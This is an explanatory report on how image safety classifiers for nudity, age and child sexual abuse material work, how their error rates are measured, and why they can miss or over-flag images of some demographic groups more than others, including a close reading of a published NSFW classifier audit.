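# Unequal protection from image safety classifiers across demographic groups

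## What image safety classifiers do and how they can fail people

Image safety classifiers are machine-learning models that classify pictures by whether they are sexual, show a minor, or show child sexual abuse. Social media companies use them to screen uploads, child-protection bodies use them to sort reported files, and AI image generator companies use them to block abusive pictures. In November 2026, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, reported that its new classifier caught about 61% of the abuse images tagged as Black and between 84.5% and 90.3% of those tagged with any other racial group (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026, *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*).

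A label such as "Black" here describes the person in the picture. The person who uploads or requests the picture is often someone else, and an image classifier has no information about them. For example, a man may request an image of a woman, and the child in an abuse image is usually not the person sharing it. A gap between groups is therefore a difference in how the technology handles pictures of them, which may not match any difference in how it treats its users.

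### Three kinds of classifier, and hash matching

An NSFW ("not safe for work") classifier scores how likely an image is to be sexual or otherwise unfit for general view. In *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering*, Leu, Nakashima and Garcia (2024) examined three designs that dataset builders and image generators had used in practice. The first is a convolutional neural network, a model that learns visual patterns from labelled examples. It scores each image for five categories (neutral, drawings, "sexy", porn and hentai), and an image counts as NSFW when its porn score passes 0.7. The second builds on CLIP, a model that turns images and text into lists of numbers, called embeddings, so that an image's embedding is close to those of words that describe it. A small classifier trained on about 242,000 images then converts the embedding into a single score. The third, the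 safety checker in version 1.5 of the openly available image generator Stable Diffusion, uses CLIP without extra training. It compares an image's embedding with those of 17 NSFW concepts, which its makers have not disclosed, and flags the image if any of them is close enough.

There is no settled line between safe and unsafe for these models to learn. *State-of-the-Art in Nudity Classification* (2023) compares the datasets that researchers use for training and testing, and finds that the label "sexy" covers explicit nudity, bikinis, lingerie and cleavage in one dataset but excludes explicit nudity in another. Two NSFW classifiers can therefore disagree about a beach photograph even when each applies its own labels correctly.

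An age estimator gives a person's likely age, usually from the face. An abuse classifier is a model trained on confirmed child sexual abuse material (CSAM) to recognise new abuse images. Hive's *CSAM Detection*, the documentation for one such product, describes how the system converts an image into an embedding, permanently deletes the image, and scores the embedding between 0 and 1 for each class. Few organisations can build such a model, since possessing the training material is a crime in most countries. OpenAI worked with the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US body that receives reports of CSAM, and trained its classifier on access-controlled images from past cases.

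OpenAI's developer guide *Build with child safety in mind* explains that hash matching makes a digital fingerprint of an image and compares it with fingerprints of known CSAM. The fingerprints are "perceptual", meaning that a copy still matches after someone has resized or compressed it. A platform needs both the matching software, such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA, and a list of hashes from an organisation such as NCMEC. Unlike a classifier, the software does not judge what the picture shows, so the child's skin tone or age does not affect the comparison. However, the list covers only abuse images that people have found and confirmed, so skin tone or age can still matter if they find fewer images from some groups.

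Hash matching cannot catch a newly made image because nobody has confirmed it yet, so no list contains its fingerprint. ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026), from a group that builds open-source safety tools, traces such images to generative AI and to harms such as sextortion (in which an offender threatens to publish sexual pictures of the victim) and sadistic online exploitation. Classifiers are needed to find this new material. *Why AI ‘Model Cards’ Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* (François, Mitchell and colleagues, 2026) counted fewer than five on the market in April 2026. Two of them, Safer from the child-safety organisation Thorn and Google's Content Safety API, made up the overwhelming majority of the third-party tools that platforms had disclosed.

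### Learning from abuse images, or inferring abuse from nudity and age

A company without access to confirmed CSAM can instead use the proxy method, which doesn't require training a model on illegal images. The company runs a nudity detector and an age estimator on the same picture and treats "nude" plus "under 18" as a sign of abuse.

The proxy method misses any abuse image that does not trigger both the nudity detector and the age estimator. François and colleagues give two examples, images in which the child's face is not visible and images in which the nudity is not explicit, and say that a model trained on real CSAM can detect a broader range of signs. Suppose the nudity detector flags 90 of every 100 abuse images, and the age estimator puts the child under 18 in 90 of every 100. If their errors are unrelated, the two together catch only 81. If the age estimator tends to overestimate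 the ages of children in one group, the method will miss more abuse images of children in that group, even if the nudity detector works equally well for every group. The method can also wrongly flag images that contain both nudity and a child, such as a family photograph of a baby in the bath.

Abuse classifiers learn from cases that somebody has already found and verified, so they can miss abuse that looks different. If the verified material includes few children of a certain age or appearance, the model has few examples of them to learn from. ROOST notes that OpenAI's classifier is weaker on images of the youngest children and of some demographic groups. Only a test can show which of the two methods works better for a given group, and buyers are badly placed to run one. According to François and colleagues, an engineer comparing products typically cannot find out which method a vendor uses.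 OpenAI (2026) published its results in the first model card for any CSAM classifier. A model card is a short public document that describes a model's purpose, test results and limits.

### How to count the errors

A classifier produces a score, and someone has to decide what score is high enough to act on. That cut-off is the threshold. In symbols, a classifier C flags an image I when C(I) > t, where t is the threshold. Everything else follows from counting what lands on each side of it. Take an invented test on 2,000 images, half of them abusive:

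| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abusive images | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Harmless images | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of abusive images that the classifier flags, here 800 out of 1,000, or 80%. The miss rate is one minus recall, or 20%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless images that the classifier flags, here 10 out of 1,000, or 1%. Precision is the share of flagged images that are abusive, here 800 out of 810, or just under 99%. For an NSFW classifier, the definitions are the same with "explicit" in place of "abusive". Lowering the threshold can only add images to the flagged column, so recall and the false positive rate can rise but not fall.

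Precision is harder to interpret than the other measures because it depends on how common abuse is among the images tested. On a platform where 100 of every million uploads are abusive, the same classifier still flags 80 of the 100, but it also wrongly flags 1% of the other 999,900 images, which is 9,999 false alarms. Precision drops from 99% to under 1%, though the model hasn't changed. OpenAI warns in its model card about this difference between a test set and real traffic, and ROOST lists an explanation of it among the things safety teams need to plan for human review. The same effect can distort comparisons between groups, because if abusive images make up a larger share of one group's pictures in a test set, precision will look better for that group even where recall and the false positive rate are identical.

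### The detectors in use in 2026

Tools for detecting sexual images range from small, fast models to large ones that reason about a picture in words. *KidsNanny* (Panchal, Talsaniya and colleagues, 2026) compares several of them on the same 1,054 images, of which 683 were sexual and unsafe and 371 were safe. NudeNet is an object detector that looks for particular body parts. FalconsAI, AdamCodd's detector and Freepik's detector are vision transformers, a newer type of image-recognition network, and label the picture as a whole. ShieldGemma 2 and LlavaGuard are vision-language models, which handle images and text together, and they apply a written safety policy. Panchal and colleagues' own system, also called KidsNanny, screens the image first, then passes a list of detected objects and any text found in the picture to a language model.

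The results varied widely. FalconsAI's model had the best precision, 91%, but missed 59% of the unsafe images. ShieldGemma 2 missed only about 6%, but its precision was 65%, hardly better than flagging every image, since 65% of the set was unsafe. Going by the published figures, it flagged roughly nine in ten of the safe images. That may be due more to the threshold or the wording of the instructions than to the model, because the overall score Panchal and colleagues got for ShieldGemma 2 differed noticeably from the one its developers had published. LlavaGuard was more balanced, with 83% recall and 86% precision, but took over four seconds per image, while the small models took a few hundredths of a second or less. Panchal and colleagues did not break down the results by the people depicted and leave that for future work.

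None of these is a classifier for child sexual abuse material (CSAM), and a good NSFW classifier is no substitute for one. OpenAI tells developers that its general moderation tool does not replace dedicated CSAM detection; the tool's category for sexual content involving minors covers only text. The main tools for detecting new abuse images are Thorn's Safer, Google's Content Safety API and, since November 2026, OpenAI's own classifier, which approved organisations can use for free.

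### Where the filters sit around an image generator

Filters can be applied as early as the training data. Builders of image datasets collect billions of pictures from the web and can run an NSFW or abuse classifier over them before a generator is trained. OpenAI (2025) says that it filters CSAM out of its training material, and Thorn markets a single abuse classifier for training sets, user inputs and generated outputs. Errors at this stage are hard to undo, because the model is trained on any abuse images the filter misses and without any ordinary pictures it wrongly removes. The non-profit LAION supplied an NSFW classifier with its dataset of five billion image-text pairs but, as Leu and colleagues point out, left users to apply it. LAION withdrew the dataset after researchers identified thousands of instances of suspected CSAM in it.

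Once a generator is open to the public, filters can check the user's written prompt, any picture the user uploads for editing, and the finished image. Hash matching is mainly useful for uploads, because a user may upload a known abuse image. *Our Approach to Child Safety*, from Runway, a company that makes video and image generators, describes scanning all user-provided content against hash databases and with an abuse classifier. OpenAI runs Thorn's classifier on uploads to its products. Output checks must rely on classifiers, because a newly generated image isn't in any hash database. When Stable Diffusion's checker flags an output, the user gets a black square.

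OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) shows how much each layer contributes. The company wrote prompts meant to produce forbidden images of all kinds, including violent and sexual ones, and used a grading model to decide which of the resulting images broke its rules. In the standard mode, 685 of 3,112 (22.0%) did. The image check caught 87.3% of these and the prompt check caught 77.2%. Together they caught 96.1%, missing 27 images. In the slower "thinking" mode, only 6.7% of attempts produced forbidden images, but the filters caught a smaller share of them, 87.5%.

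Those figures are averages over every kind of violation and person, and the system card does not break them down by who appears in the picture. The layers could well differ in how much a person's appearance affects their results. Appearance can affect a prompt check only through the user's description of the person, while an image check works on the pixels, which show skin tone, build and apparent age.

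### Missed abuse and over-blocking

When a filter misses an abuse image, the image stays in circulation and the person in it bears the harm. Rodriguez and colleagues write that abuse images revictimise a child each time someone views them. Missing a new image is more serious. François and colleagues write that new images are the most likely to show a child in active, ongoing harm, and a flag may be the first sign of that harm to reach anyone who can help.

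Over-blocking harms a wider range of people. A platform may remove a woman's holiday photograph, and an artist may lose visibility and income. Some of the people affected never posted anything. Leu and colleagues argue that NSFW classifiers that wrongly flag women more often than men will reduce the number of images of women in training data and in what generators produce. A false positive from an abuse classifier can be much more serious for the uploader. OpenAI bans accounts that upload CSAM and reports them to NCMEC, so a parent with an innocent picture depends on a human reviewer noticing the mistake. Review also takes time and exposes reviewers to disturbing material.

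Each harm has its own measure. The detection gap is the difference in recall between groups of people depicted. If a classifier catches 90% of abuse images of one group and 70% of another, the gap is 20 percentage points. The over-blocking gap is the difference in false positive rates. Measuring both gaps requires ordinary photographs, which can reveal only over-blocking, and confirmed abuse images, which can reveal only misses. A classifier may have a low false positive rate for some group simply because it flags fewer pictures of that group, including abusive ones, so a low rate alone does not show that the group is well protected.

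Computing either gap requires sorting the people in the images into groups. Researchers mostly use perceived attributes, such as gender, skin tone or age as judged by an annotator from the image, which brings its own problems. Leu and colleagues had only two skin labels, lighter and darker, but finer scales exist. The Fitzpatrick scale, from dermatology, has six skin types based on how readily skin burns and tans in sunlight. The Monk scale, which the sociologist Ellis Monk developed and Google released in 2022, has ten shades that annotators match by eye. It was designed to represent darker skin better than the Fitzpatrick scale does.

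## Why one threshold can miss some groups more than others

A classifier can apply the same threshold to every image and still miss abuse of one group more often than abuse of another. This happens when the model gives lower scores to abuse images of one group, so more of those images fall below the threshold.

A good classifier gives most abusive images high scores and most harmless images low scores. But the two score distributions, meaning the pattern of scores for each kind of image, usually overlap, so any threshold within the overlap misses some abusive images and flags some harmless ones.

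### An invented example with two groups

In this invented example, a classifier's scores follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 1. Harmless images have a mean score of 0 in both groups. Abusive images have a mean score of 3.33 for group A and 2.73 for group B. The platform sets its threshold at 2.33, which about 1% of harmless images exceed.

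Group A's abusive images score, on average, one standard deviation above the threshold. In a normal distribution, 84.1% of values are higher than the point one standard deviation below the mean, so recall for group A is 84.1%. Group B's mean is only 0.40 standard deviations above the threshold, so its recall is 65.5%. In general, recall is Φ(m − t), where m is the mean score of the group's abusive images and t is the threshold, both in standard deviations, and Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x.

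The platform could lower its threshold to 1.73. That would raise recall for group B to 84.1%, but it would also raise recall for group A to 94.5% and the false positive rate to 4.2%. For every million harmless images, the classifier would wrongly flag about 42,000 instead of 10,000.

| Threshold | False positive rate | Recall, group A | Recall, group B | Detection gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.73 | 4.2% | 94.5% | 84.1% | 10.4 points |
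| 2.33 | 1.0% | 84.1% | 65.5% | 18.6 points |
| 3.33 | 0.04% | 50.0% | 27.4% | 22.6 points |

The model is the same in every row, so the size of the gap depends partly on the platform's threshold. A platform that uses a stricter threshold than the vendor tested may have a larger gap than the vendor reported. François and colleagues write that safety teams set thresholds incorrectly when they have no data on how a model performs.

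The size of the gap also depends on how one measures it. Lowering the threshold from 2.33 to 1.73 nearly halves the difference in recall, but the ratio of group B's miss rate to group A's rises from 2.2 to 2.9, because group A's miss rate falls by a larger proportion. Someone who looked only at the ratio would think group B was worse off, although both groups are better protected than before.

The shift of 0.6 between the groups is not unrealistically large. If OpenAI's classifier scores followed bell curves like these, the recall figures that Rodriguez and colleagues quote for the classifier would correspond to a shift of 0.7 to 1.0 standard deviations for images tagged as Black.

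Researchers have measured such differences in face recognition, where software scores how similar two photographs are and a threshold determines whether they count as the same person. Robinson, Livitz and colleagues (2020), in *Face Recognition*, assembled 20,000 photographs of 800 people, divided equally among eight groups by ethnicity and gender. Scores for pairs showing the same person differed between groups in both average and spread. With a single threshold set to give one false match in 10,000 overall, white men had about twice that rate. *Balancing Biases and Preserving Privacy on Balanced Faces in the Wild* (2021) also reports that, with one fixed threshold, the false positive rates of individual groups differ drastically from the average. These systems were older and did a different job, but a single threshold can produce unequal error rates whatever the score is for.

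A classifier may also give lower scores to abusive images of some groups because those images are harder for it to classify. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) notes that models tend to give less extreme scores to members of a group for which prediction is harder, so a system that selects the highest scores will pick fewer of them. A classifier that has learned less about abusive images of one group will more often give them middling scores, which fall below a high threshold.

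### Fewer false alarms can come with more misses

In the example so far, harmless images score the same in both groups. In an invented group C, every kind of image scores 0.6 lower than in group A, so harmless images average −0.6 and abusive ones 2.73. At the threshold of 2.33, the classifier flags about 0.17% of group C's harmless images, roughly a sixth of the rate for group A. It also misses 34.5% of the abusive ones, the same share as for group B.

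An auditor who tested only ordinary photographs would conclude that the classifier treats group C best. Leu and colleagues tested NSFW classifiers on such photographs but could not measure misses, because they lacked properly annotated sets of explicit images. The lower false positive rate they found for people with darker skin could therefore reflect either greater accuracy or lower scores on all images of that group, including explicit ones.

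Groups B and C have the same recall but different problems. Group C's abusive images score 3.33 higher than its harmless ones, just as group A's do, so the model separates abusive from harmless images equally well in both groups. A threshold of 1.73 for group C alone would give it the same recall and false positive rate as group A. No threshold would do that for group B, because the scores of its abusive and harmless images overlap more. To tell which problem a group has, an auditor needs scores for both its abusive and its harmless images.

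### How errors multiply in the proxy method

The proxy method flags an abuse image only if it passes both thresholds, one for nudity and one for age, so the method's recall is the product of the two models' rates if their errors are independent. Suppose that for group A, the nudity detector catches 95% of abuse images and the age estimator puts the child under 18 in 90% of them. The method then catches 0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5% of the images. If the rates for group B are 90% and 75%, it catches 0.90 × 0.75 = 67.5%. The gap between the groups is 18 points for the combined method, compared with 5 points for the nudity detector and 15 for the age estimator.

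The errors may well not be independent. For example, both models could miss the same badly lit picture. If their misses overlap like this, the system would catch more than the product of the two recall rates, but no more than the weaker model catches alone. Whatever the overlap, recall in this example must be between 85% and 90% for group A and between 65% and 75% for group B, so the gap is between 10 and 25 points.

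Recognising children in varied pictures is harder than these invented rates imply. *A Manually Annotated Image-Caption Dataset for Detecting Children in the Wild* (Kireev, Meier and colleagues, 2025) describes 10,000 labelled web images of people, including drawings, statues and bodies without a visible face. Of these, 1,675 showed someone who appeared to be under 18. The researchers tested a commercial Amazon service that finds faces and gives an age range for each. When they counted a person as a child if the bottom of the range was below 18, they found 64.1% of the child images and wrongly flagged 5.1% of the rest. Using the middle of the range, they found 61.0% and wrongly flagged 2.5%. On a similar mix of images, even a perfect nudity detector could not lift the proxy method's recall above 64%.

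An age estimator causes different harms when it guesses too high than when it guesses too low. If it guesses 19 for a 16-year-old, the system treats an abuse image as adult pornography and misses it. If it guesses 17 for a 20-year-old, the system raises a false alarm by treating a lawful image as abuse.

A bias in one direction reduces one harm and increases the other. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the estimator's guesses are right on average, with a standard deviation of four years. It will put about 77% of 15-year-olds and 23% of 21-year-olds under 18. If it adds two years to every guess for one group, those figures fall to 60% and 11% for that group. Its children lose protection and its adults get fewer false alarms, as in group C. An error of two years makes little difference for a five-year-old, so this kind of miss mainly affects teenagers.

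Some systems combine their parts less rigidly. In *Evaluating Performance of an Adult Pornography Classifier for Child Sexual Abuse Detection*, Al-Nabki, Fidalgo and colleagues (2020) describe 4NSEEK, a police tool from a European project that analyses a file's name, looks for sexual organs, scores the image for pornography and estimates the age and gender of any face. It combines the results into a single score from 0 to 9. A combined score can, in principle, let strong evidence from one part make up for weak evidence from another, so the simple product would no longer apply. But if several parts give lower scores for the same group, combining them will not remove the gap.

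### When abuse is rare, most flags can be wrong

The base rate is the share of images that are abusive. At the base rate of 1 in 10,000 from the earlier example of a platform's uploads, a classifier with 84% recall and a 1% false positive rate has a precision of about 0.8%.

Real systems can do much better. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), reviewers at fal, an early user of OpenAI's new classifier, confirmed 72% of its high-confidence flags as new CSAM. If fal's base rate were 1 in 10,000 and the classifier's recall were 84%, that precision would require a false positive rate of about 3 in 100,000. But abuse may be more common than that among the images fal checks, and counting only high-confidence flags usually lowers recall. The 72% alone doesn't show which explanation is correct or how much abuse the classifier missed.

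Precision can also change a great deal while recall stays the same. OpenAI estimated that its new classifier would flag 48% fewer user uploads than its existing tool while finding about the same number of abusive images, so each flag would be about twice as likely to be correct. This would greatly help reviewers and people whose harmless pictures would no longer be flagged, but children in abuse images would be no more likely to be found.

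### Three standards of equal treatment, and why they conflict

Fairness across groups could mean equal recall, equal false positive rates, or equal precision, where a flag is equally likely to be right whoever is in the picture. A classifier generally can't meet all three standards when base rates differ between groups.

COMPAS is a tool that scores criminal defendants on how likely they are to reoffend. ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to be labeled high-risk. Northpointe, the tool's maker, replied that a high-risk label was equally accurate for both groups. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) showed that the two findings were compatible, and that the first followed from the second because 51% of the Black defendants in the data reoffended, compared with 39% of the white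 defendants.

Chouldechova's proof rests on one equation. In the terms used for image classifiers, with p as the base rate, it is:

false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision × recall

If precision and recall are the same in two groups but p differs, the false positive rates must differ too. The equation follows from the definitions of the four quantities, so it holds for any classifier that correctly flags at least one abusive image.

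A platform that tries to be fair by equalising precision across groups could create a large gap in detection. Suppose a classifier has 84.1% recall and a 1% false positive rate for two groups, but abuse makes up 1 in 1,000 pictures of the first group and 1 in 10,000 of the second. Precision is then about 7.8% for the first group and 0.8% for the second. The platform might regard the lower figure as unfair to the second group, because nearly all of that group's flagged pictures are harmless. It could equalise precision by raising the threshold for that group alone, but if the group's scores followed bell curves like group A's, its recall would fall from 84% to about 54%.

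Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result about scores before anyone applies a threshold. They considered three conditions. The first is calibration within groups, which in this setting would mean that 80% of the images that score 0.8 in any group are abusive. The second is that abusive images have the same average score in every group, and the third is that harmless images do too. All three can hold only if base rates are equal or prediction is perfect, and coming close to all three requires coming close to one of those cases.

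The exception for perfect prediction matters more for images than for criminal defendants. Nobody can know for certain whether a defendant will reoffend, but a trained reviewer can usually tell whether a picture shows abuse, so better classifiers could shrink the conflict considerably. The main difficulty is judging age. Kireev and colleagues' two annotators could not agree on 63 of their 10,000 images because they disagreed about how old someone looked.

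But a classifier can meet all three conditions without being useful. Kleinberg and colleagues note that when base rates are equal, a model can satisfy them by giving everyone the same score. Such a model would not help find abuse. Equal recall has a similar weakness, since a developer could achieve it by making detection worse for the better-protected group.

*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) argues against equalising error rates. If scores are accurate probabilities and each kind of mistake is equally harmful for everyone, the best policy is to act above a single probability and accept the resulting error rates. In the simplest case, that threshold is the harm of a false alarm divided by the combined harm of a false alarm and a miss. If missing abuse is 99 times as bad as wrongly flagging a harmless picture, a platform should flag anything with at least a 1% chance of being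 abusive. Error rates will still differ if one group has more borderline cases. On this view, the proofs that fairness criteria conflict show "incompatibilities between various problematic fairness criteria" rather than a deep limit on what a fair system can do.

The objection is a good reason not to treat every gap as proof of a badly chosen threshold. But it holds only if the scores are close to the true probabilities for every group, and that is in doubt when a classifier misses more abuse of one group. If a reviewer can recognise abuse in pictures that the model scores as uncertain, the uncertainty comes from the model. The objection is also a weak argument against measuring recall by group, because low recall would be one sign that the scores are wrong.

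For missed abuse, then, equal recall is the most relevant of the three standards, and for over-blocking it is equal false positive rates.

### What could cause the differences

Measuring a gap in recall does not show what caused it, and several causes may act together. Rodriguez and colleagues say that OpenAI should be expected to investigate why its classifier performs worse on images tagged as Black. There are at least four possible causes, and each would need different evidence.

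The model may have had too few training images of the group. The training set for the face-recognition model in Robinson and colleagues' study was about 85% white, 3% Asian and 2% Indian, and the model performed worst on Asian and Indian women. This is consistent with the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the model also performed worse on women in general. A stronger test would be to retrain the same model with more images of the group, change nothing else, and see whether the gap narrows. Even counting the existing images can be difficult. Leu and colleagues found few details about how developers had trained the NSFW classifiers they examined, and OpenAI depends on datasets from third parties.

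The balance between abusive and harmless training images matters as well as the total. Suppose a group appears often in the harmless images but rarely in the abusive ones, so that the odds of abuse seem ten times lower for that group. A model that learns this pattern, and whose scores behave like probabilities, will give a picture of someone in that group a score of 0.47 if an otherwise identical picture of someone else would score 0.90. Scores on harmless images would fall too, as in group C. To check for this imbalance, a developer would need to count each group separately in the abusive and harmless images.

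Label errors are another possible cause. If annotators tend to judge teenagers in one group to be adults, they may mark abuse images of those teenagers as lawful, and the model will learn the same mistake. Kireev and colleagues' annotators agreed on over 99% of images, but this is weak evidence of accuracy because annotators might share a bias. Robinson and colleagues gave 120 white American and Chinese participants pairs of faces to match, and concluded that human perception probably has a bias similar to the software's. A body with legal access to the records could better check age labels by comparing them with documented ages, such as those of identified victims.

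Errors in the test labels can distort the measured gap. If annotators put 10% of the people in two equally large groups into the wrong group at random, a true gap of 18.6 points will appear as about 14.9. Racial labels also make the causes of a gap harder to identify because, as Rodriguez and colleagues point out, US racial categories do not measure physical appearance. A gap between racial groups could come from skin tone, facial features or differences in where the pictures came from.

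Image quality and lighting could make a classifier miss one group more often if pictures of that group are more often dark, blurred or small, or if poor exposure removes more detail from darker skin. Low resolution alone may have little effect. When Al-Nabki and colleagues shrank test images to a quarter of their original size, their pornography detector's accuracy went from 74% to 75%. They did not report results by group, so the test does not show whether low resolution affects some groups more than others. A researcher could compare miss rates between groups for images of similar brightness and sharpness. If the gap disappeared, image quality would be the likely explanation, although the classifier would still miss children in the poorer-quality pictures.

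Finally, the model may rely on features only loosely related to sexual content, such as exposed skin or a feminine face. Early nudity detectors counted skin-coloured pixels. Al-Nabki and colleagues explain that this was unreliable because a portrait contains plenty of skin, and the wide range of human skin colours overlaps with the colours of ordinary objects. Newer models learn their own features, but these can be misleading too. Leu and colleagues mapped the pixels that contributed most to false alarms and found that female faces were prominent among them. A model that relies on such a feature could over-block women and also miss explicit images of men more often, since those images would lack the feature that raises the score. The maps help identify features to test, but showing that a feature causes the error requires changing it in otherwise identical harmless pictures and measuring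 how the score changes.

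## Audits on ordinary photographs

Anyone with a classifier and a collection of harmless photographs, labelled by the demographic group of the people in them, can audit the classifier for over-blocking by counting every flag as a false positive. The audit requires no explicit or illegal images.

In *Large image datasets*, Birhane and Prabhu (2020) found an early hint of a gap while looking for objectionable pictures in ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs used to train image-recognition models. They ran an NSFW classifier over the collection and averaged the scores for each category. The categories with the highest averages mostly showed young women, according to software that guessed gender and age. The bikini category averaged 0.859 out of 1. A high score was not necessarily a mistake, since Birhane and Prabhu confirmed that 24 pictures in that category were voyeuristic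 beach photographs.

### How the first audit worked

Leu and colleagues knew of no earlier study of how image-based NSFW classifiers treat different groups. They tested the three designs described at the start of this report, which they call NSFW-CNN, CLIP-classifier and CLIP-distance. They used each one as its developers released it.

NSFW-CNN, the convolutional network, flags an image only for a high porn score, so a picture that scores highly only for "sexy" passes. RedCaps, a dataset of images and captions, was filtered with this model. CLIP-classifier, the small network that scores CLIP embeddings, has a threshold of 0.7. Its training images came from LAION's web collection, but its makers did not specify how they chose them.

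CLIP-distance is the safety checker in Stable Diffusion. It calculates the cosine of the angle between the image's embedding and the embedding of each of its 17 concepts. The cosine is 1 when two embeddings point the same way and falls as they diverge. The checker flags an image if the cosine is above a set threshold for any concept. Nobody trained this checker on examples of explicit and harmless pictures, so its results depend on the associations between words and images that CLIP had already learned.

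The photographs came from two collections. Google Conceptual Captions (GCC) contains about 3 million captioned pictures that software gathered from the web. COCO is a smaller collection of everyday scenes that people labelled by hand. Both had labels for perceived gender and skin tone, and GCC also had labels for perceived age. Leu and colleagues kept only images in which everyone had the same label, so a picture of a man and a woman together was excluded from the gender comparison, which used 11,106 GCC images and 11,628 COCO images.

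The GCC labels, called PHASE, come from *Uncurated Image-Text Datasets* (Garcia, Hirota and colleagues, 2023). An object detector found the people, and three paid annotators judged each one. For gender, skin tone and age, the annotators saw only the part of the picture containing the person, so that the surroundings would not influence them. Agreement was very high for gender, at 0.89 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It was 0.44 for age and only 0.24 for the six Fitzpatrick skin types, though merging the six types into lighter and darker raised agreement on skin tone to 0.59. The gender results are therefore more reliable than the others.

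As a control, Leu and colleagues used 11,685 pictures from PASS, a dataset without people. CLIP-classifier wrongly flagged one of them, NSFW-CNN flagged 10 and CLIP-distance flagged 131. The paper reports NSFW-CNN's false positive rate here as 0.397%, but 10 out of 11,685 is 0.086%, a number the same table lists in the next column as the average score.

This slip affects one of the paper's conclusions. NSFW-CNN flagged 49 COCO images, or 0.42%, which is about five times the corrected rate for the control pictures, which contain no people. Leu and colleagues describe the two rates as similar. (The paper prints 0.396% for COCO, which is also slightly wrong.) Only CLIP-distance did about equally badly on both sets.

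Besides lacking labelled explicit images, Leu and colleagues had ethical concerns about downloading and keeping such material, so they measured only false positives.

### Women were flagged more often than men

All three classifiers had a higher false positive rate for women, but the size of the gap varied enormously.

| Classifier | GCC, women | GCC, men | COCO, women | COCO, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
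| NSFW-CNN | 1.25% | 0.21% | 0.83% | 0.24% |
| CLIP-classifier | 18.53% | 0.66% | 5.12% | 0.80% |
| CLIP-distance | 5.55% | 4.11% | 1.25% | 1.23% |

On GCC, CLIP-classifier flagged nearly one in five images of women, 28 times its rate for men. On COCO, it flagged women at about six times the rate for men. CLIP-distance had a small gap between women and men on GCC and practically none on COCO, where it flagged 45 of 3,611 images of women and 99 of 8,017 images of men.

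The GCC rates for women and men imply that CLIP-classifier flagged about 795 images, but the paper reports a total of 834. Even if the other 39 images all showed men, the rate for men would be only about 1.2%.

A more serious problem is that the audit treats every photograph as harmless. Google filtered pornography out of GCC when it built the dataset, but Leu and colleagues did not report checking the remaining pictures for suggestive content. They acknowledge that GCC may contain more pictures that resemble NSFW content, and they describe some of the flagged images as having a more sexually explicit tone. If more of those pictures show women, some of the flags counted as errors may be reasonable. If half of the 748 flagged images of women deserved the flag and none of the flagged images of men did, the false positive rate for women would be about 10%, still some 15 times the rate for men.

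Women and men also appear in different kinds of photographs. In the PHASE annotations, 42.8% of the women and 21% of the men are posing, while 5.1% of the women and 26.9% of the men are playing sports. A classifier that flagged only posed pictures, at the same rate for both genders, would flag women about twice as often as men. That could account for all of CLIP-distance's gap on GCC, but not for a ratio of 28. Women may also pose differently or wear less, which the annotations do not record.

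Leu and colleagues examined the flagged pictures and found that most of the women were doing ordinary things such as eating, playing sports or posing for a camera. Relatively few images of men were flagged, but a significant portion of those showed men with features associated with femininity or gender nonconformity. Leu and colleagues did not count these images, so it is unclear how much more often such men are flagged.

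Filtering can substantially change a dataset's gender balance. The GCC images in the gender comparison include 1.75 times as many pictures of men as of women. Removing everything that CLIP-classifier flagged would raise that ratio to about 2.1.

### Lighter skin and younger faces

The classifiers also flagged people with lighter skin more often. This table lists each rate followed by the number of flagged images, calculated from the published rates and group sizes.

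| Classifier | GCC, lighter | GCC, darker | COCO, lighter | COCO, darker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSFW-CNN | 0.73% (63) | 0.095% (1) | 0.49% (52) | 0.22% (3) |
| CLIP-classifier | 8.35% (719) | 1.91% (20) | 2.35% (250) | 1.18% (16) |
| CLIP-distance | 5.19% (447) | 1.62% (17) | 1.59% (169) | 0.74% (10) |

NSFW-CNN wrongly flagged one of 1,048 images of darker-skinned people in GCC, a rate of 0.095%. One more error would have doubled that rate. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to about 0.5%, which is too uncertain to conclude that the model flags lighter-skinned people eight times as often.

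Chance is unlikely to explain the whole difference. If NSFW-CNN's 64 errors had fallen at random across the GCC images, about seven would have involved pictures of darker-skinned people, and the probability of one or none would have been less than 1%. CLIP-classifier's gap is based on many more errors, and the gap is in the same direction for all three models on both collections. Leu and colleagues urge caution because their sample had about eight times as many lighter-skinned people as darker-skinned people. That imbalance makes the rates for darker-skinned people less precise, but it doesn't by itself lower them.

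Differences between the photographs are a better reason for caution, starting with gender. In the PHASE counts, women make up about 22% of the people tagged as Black and up to 38% of those tagged as White. If CLIP-classifier flagged women and men at its overall GCC rates regardless of race, it would flag about 4.7% of images of Black people and 7.5% of images of white people, because a larger share of the white people are women. That gap is nearly 3 points, compared with the 6.4 points Leu and colleagues found between skin tones. The estimate is rough, since racial categories and skin tone are different things, but it suggests that gender explains part of the skin-tone gap and probably not all of it.

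Lighter-skinned people also take up more of the picture on average in GCC, which could make any exposed skin more prominent. The object detector that Garcia and colleagues used to find people may have missed more of those with darker skin. In their test on COCO, it found 49% of darker-skinned people and 55% of lighter-skinned people. Garcia and colleagues considered this difference too small to explain why GCC has so few darker-skinned people, but the people it missed could be those in dim or distant shots, and nobody knows how the NSFW classifiers would have scored them.

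Results by age are available only for GCC.

| Classifier | 0–14 (745 images) | 15–29 (2,535) | 30–64 (2,980) | 65 and over (223) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSFW-CNN | 1.07% | 0.91% | 0.37% | 0% |
| CLIP-classifier | 1.21% | 12.31% | 3.52% | 0% |
| CLIP-distance | 9.13% | 6.79% | 3.99% | 5.83% |

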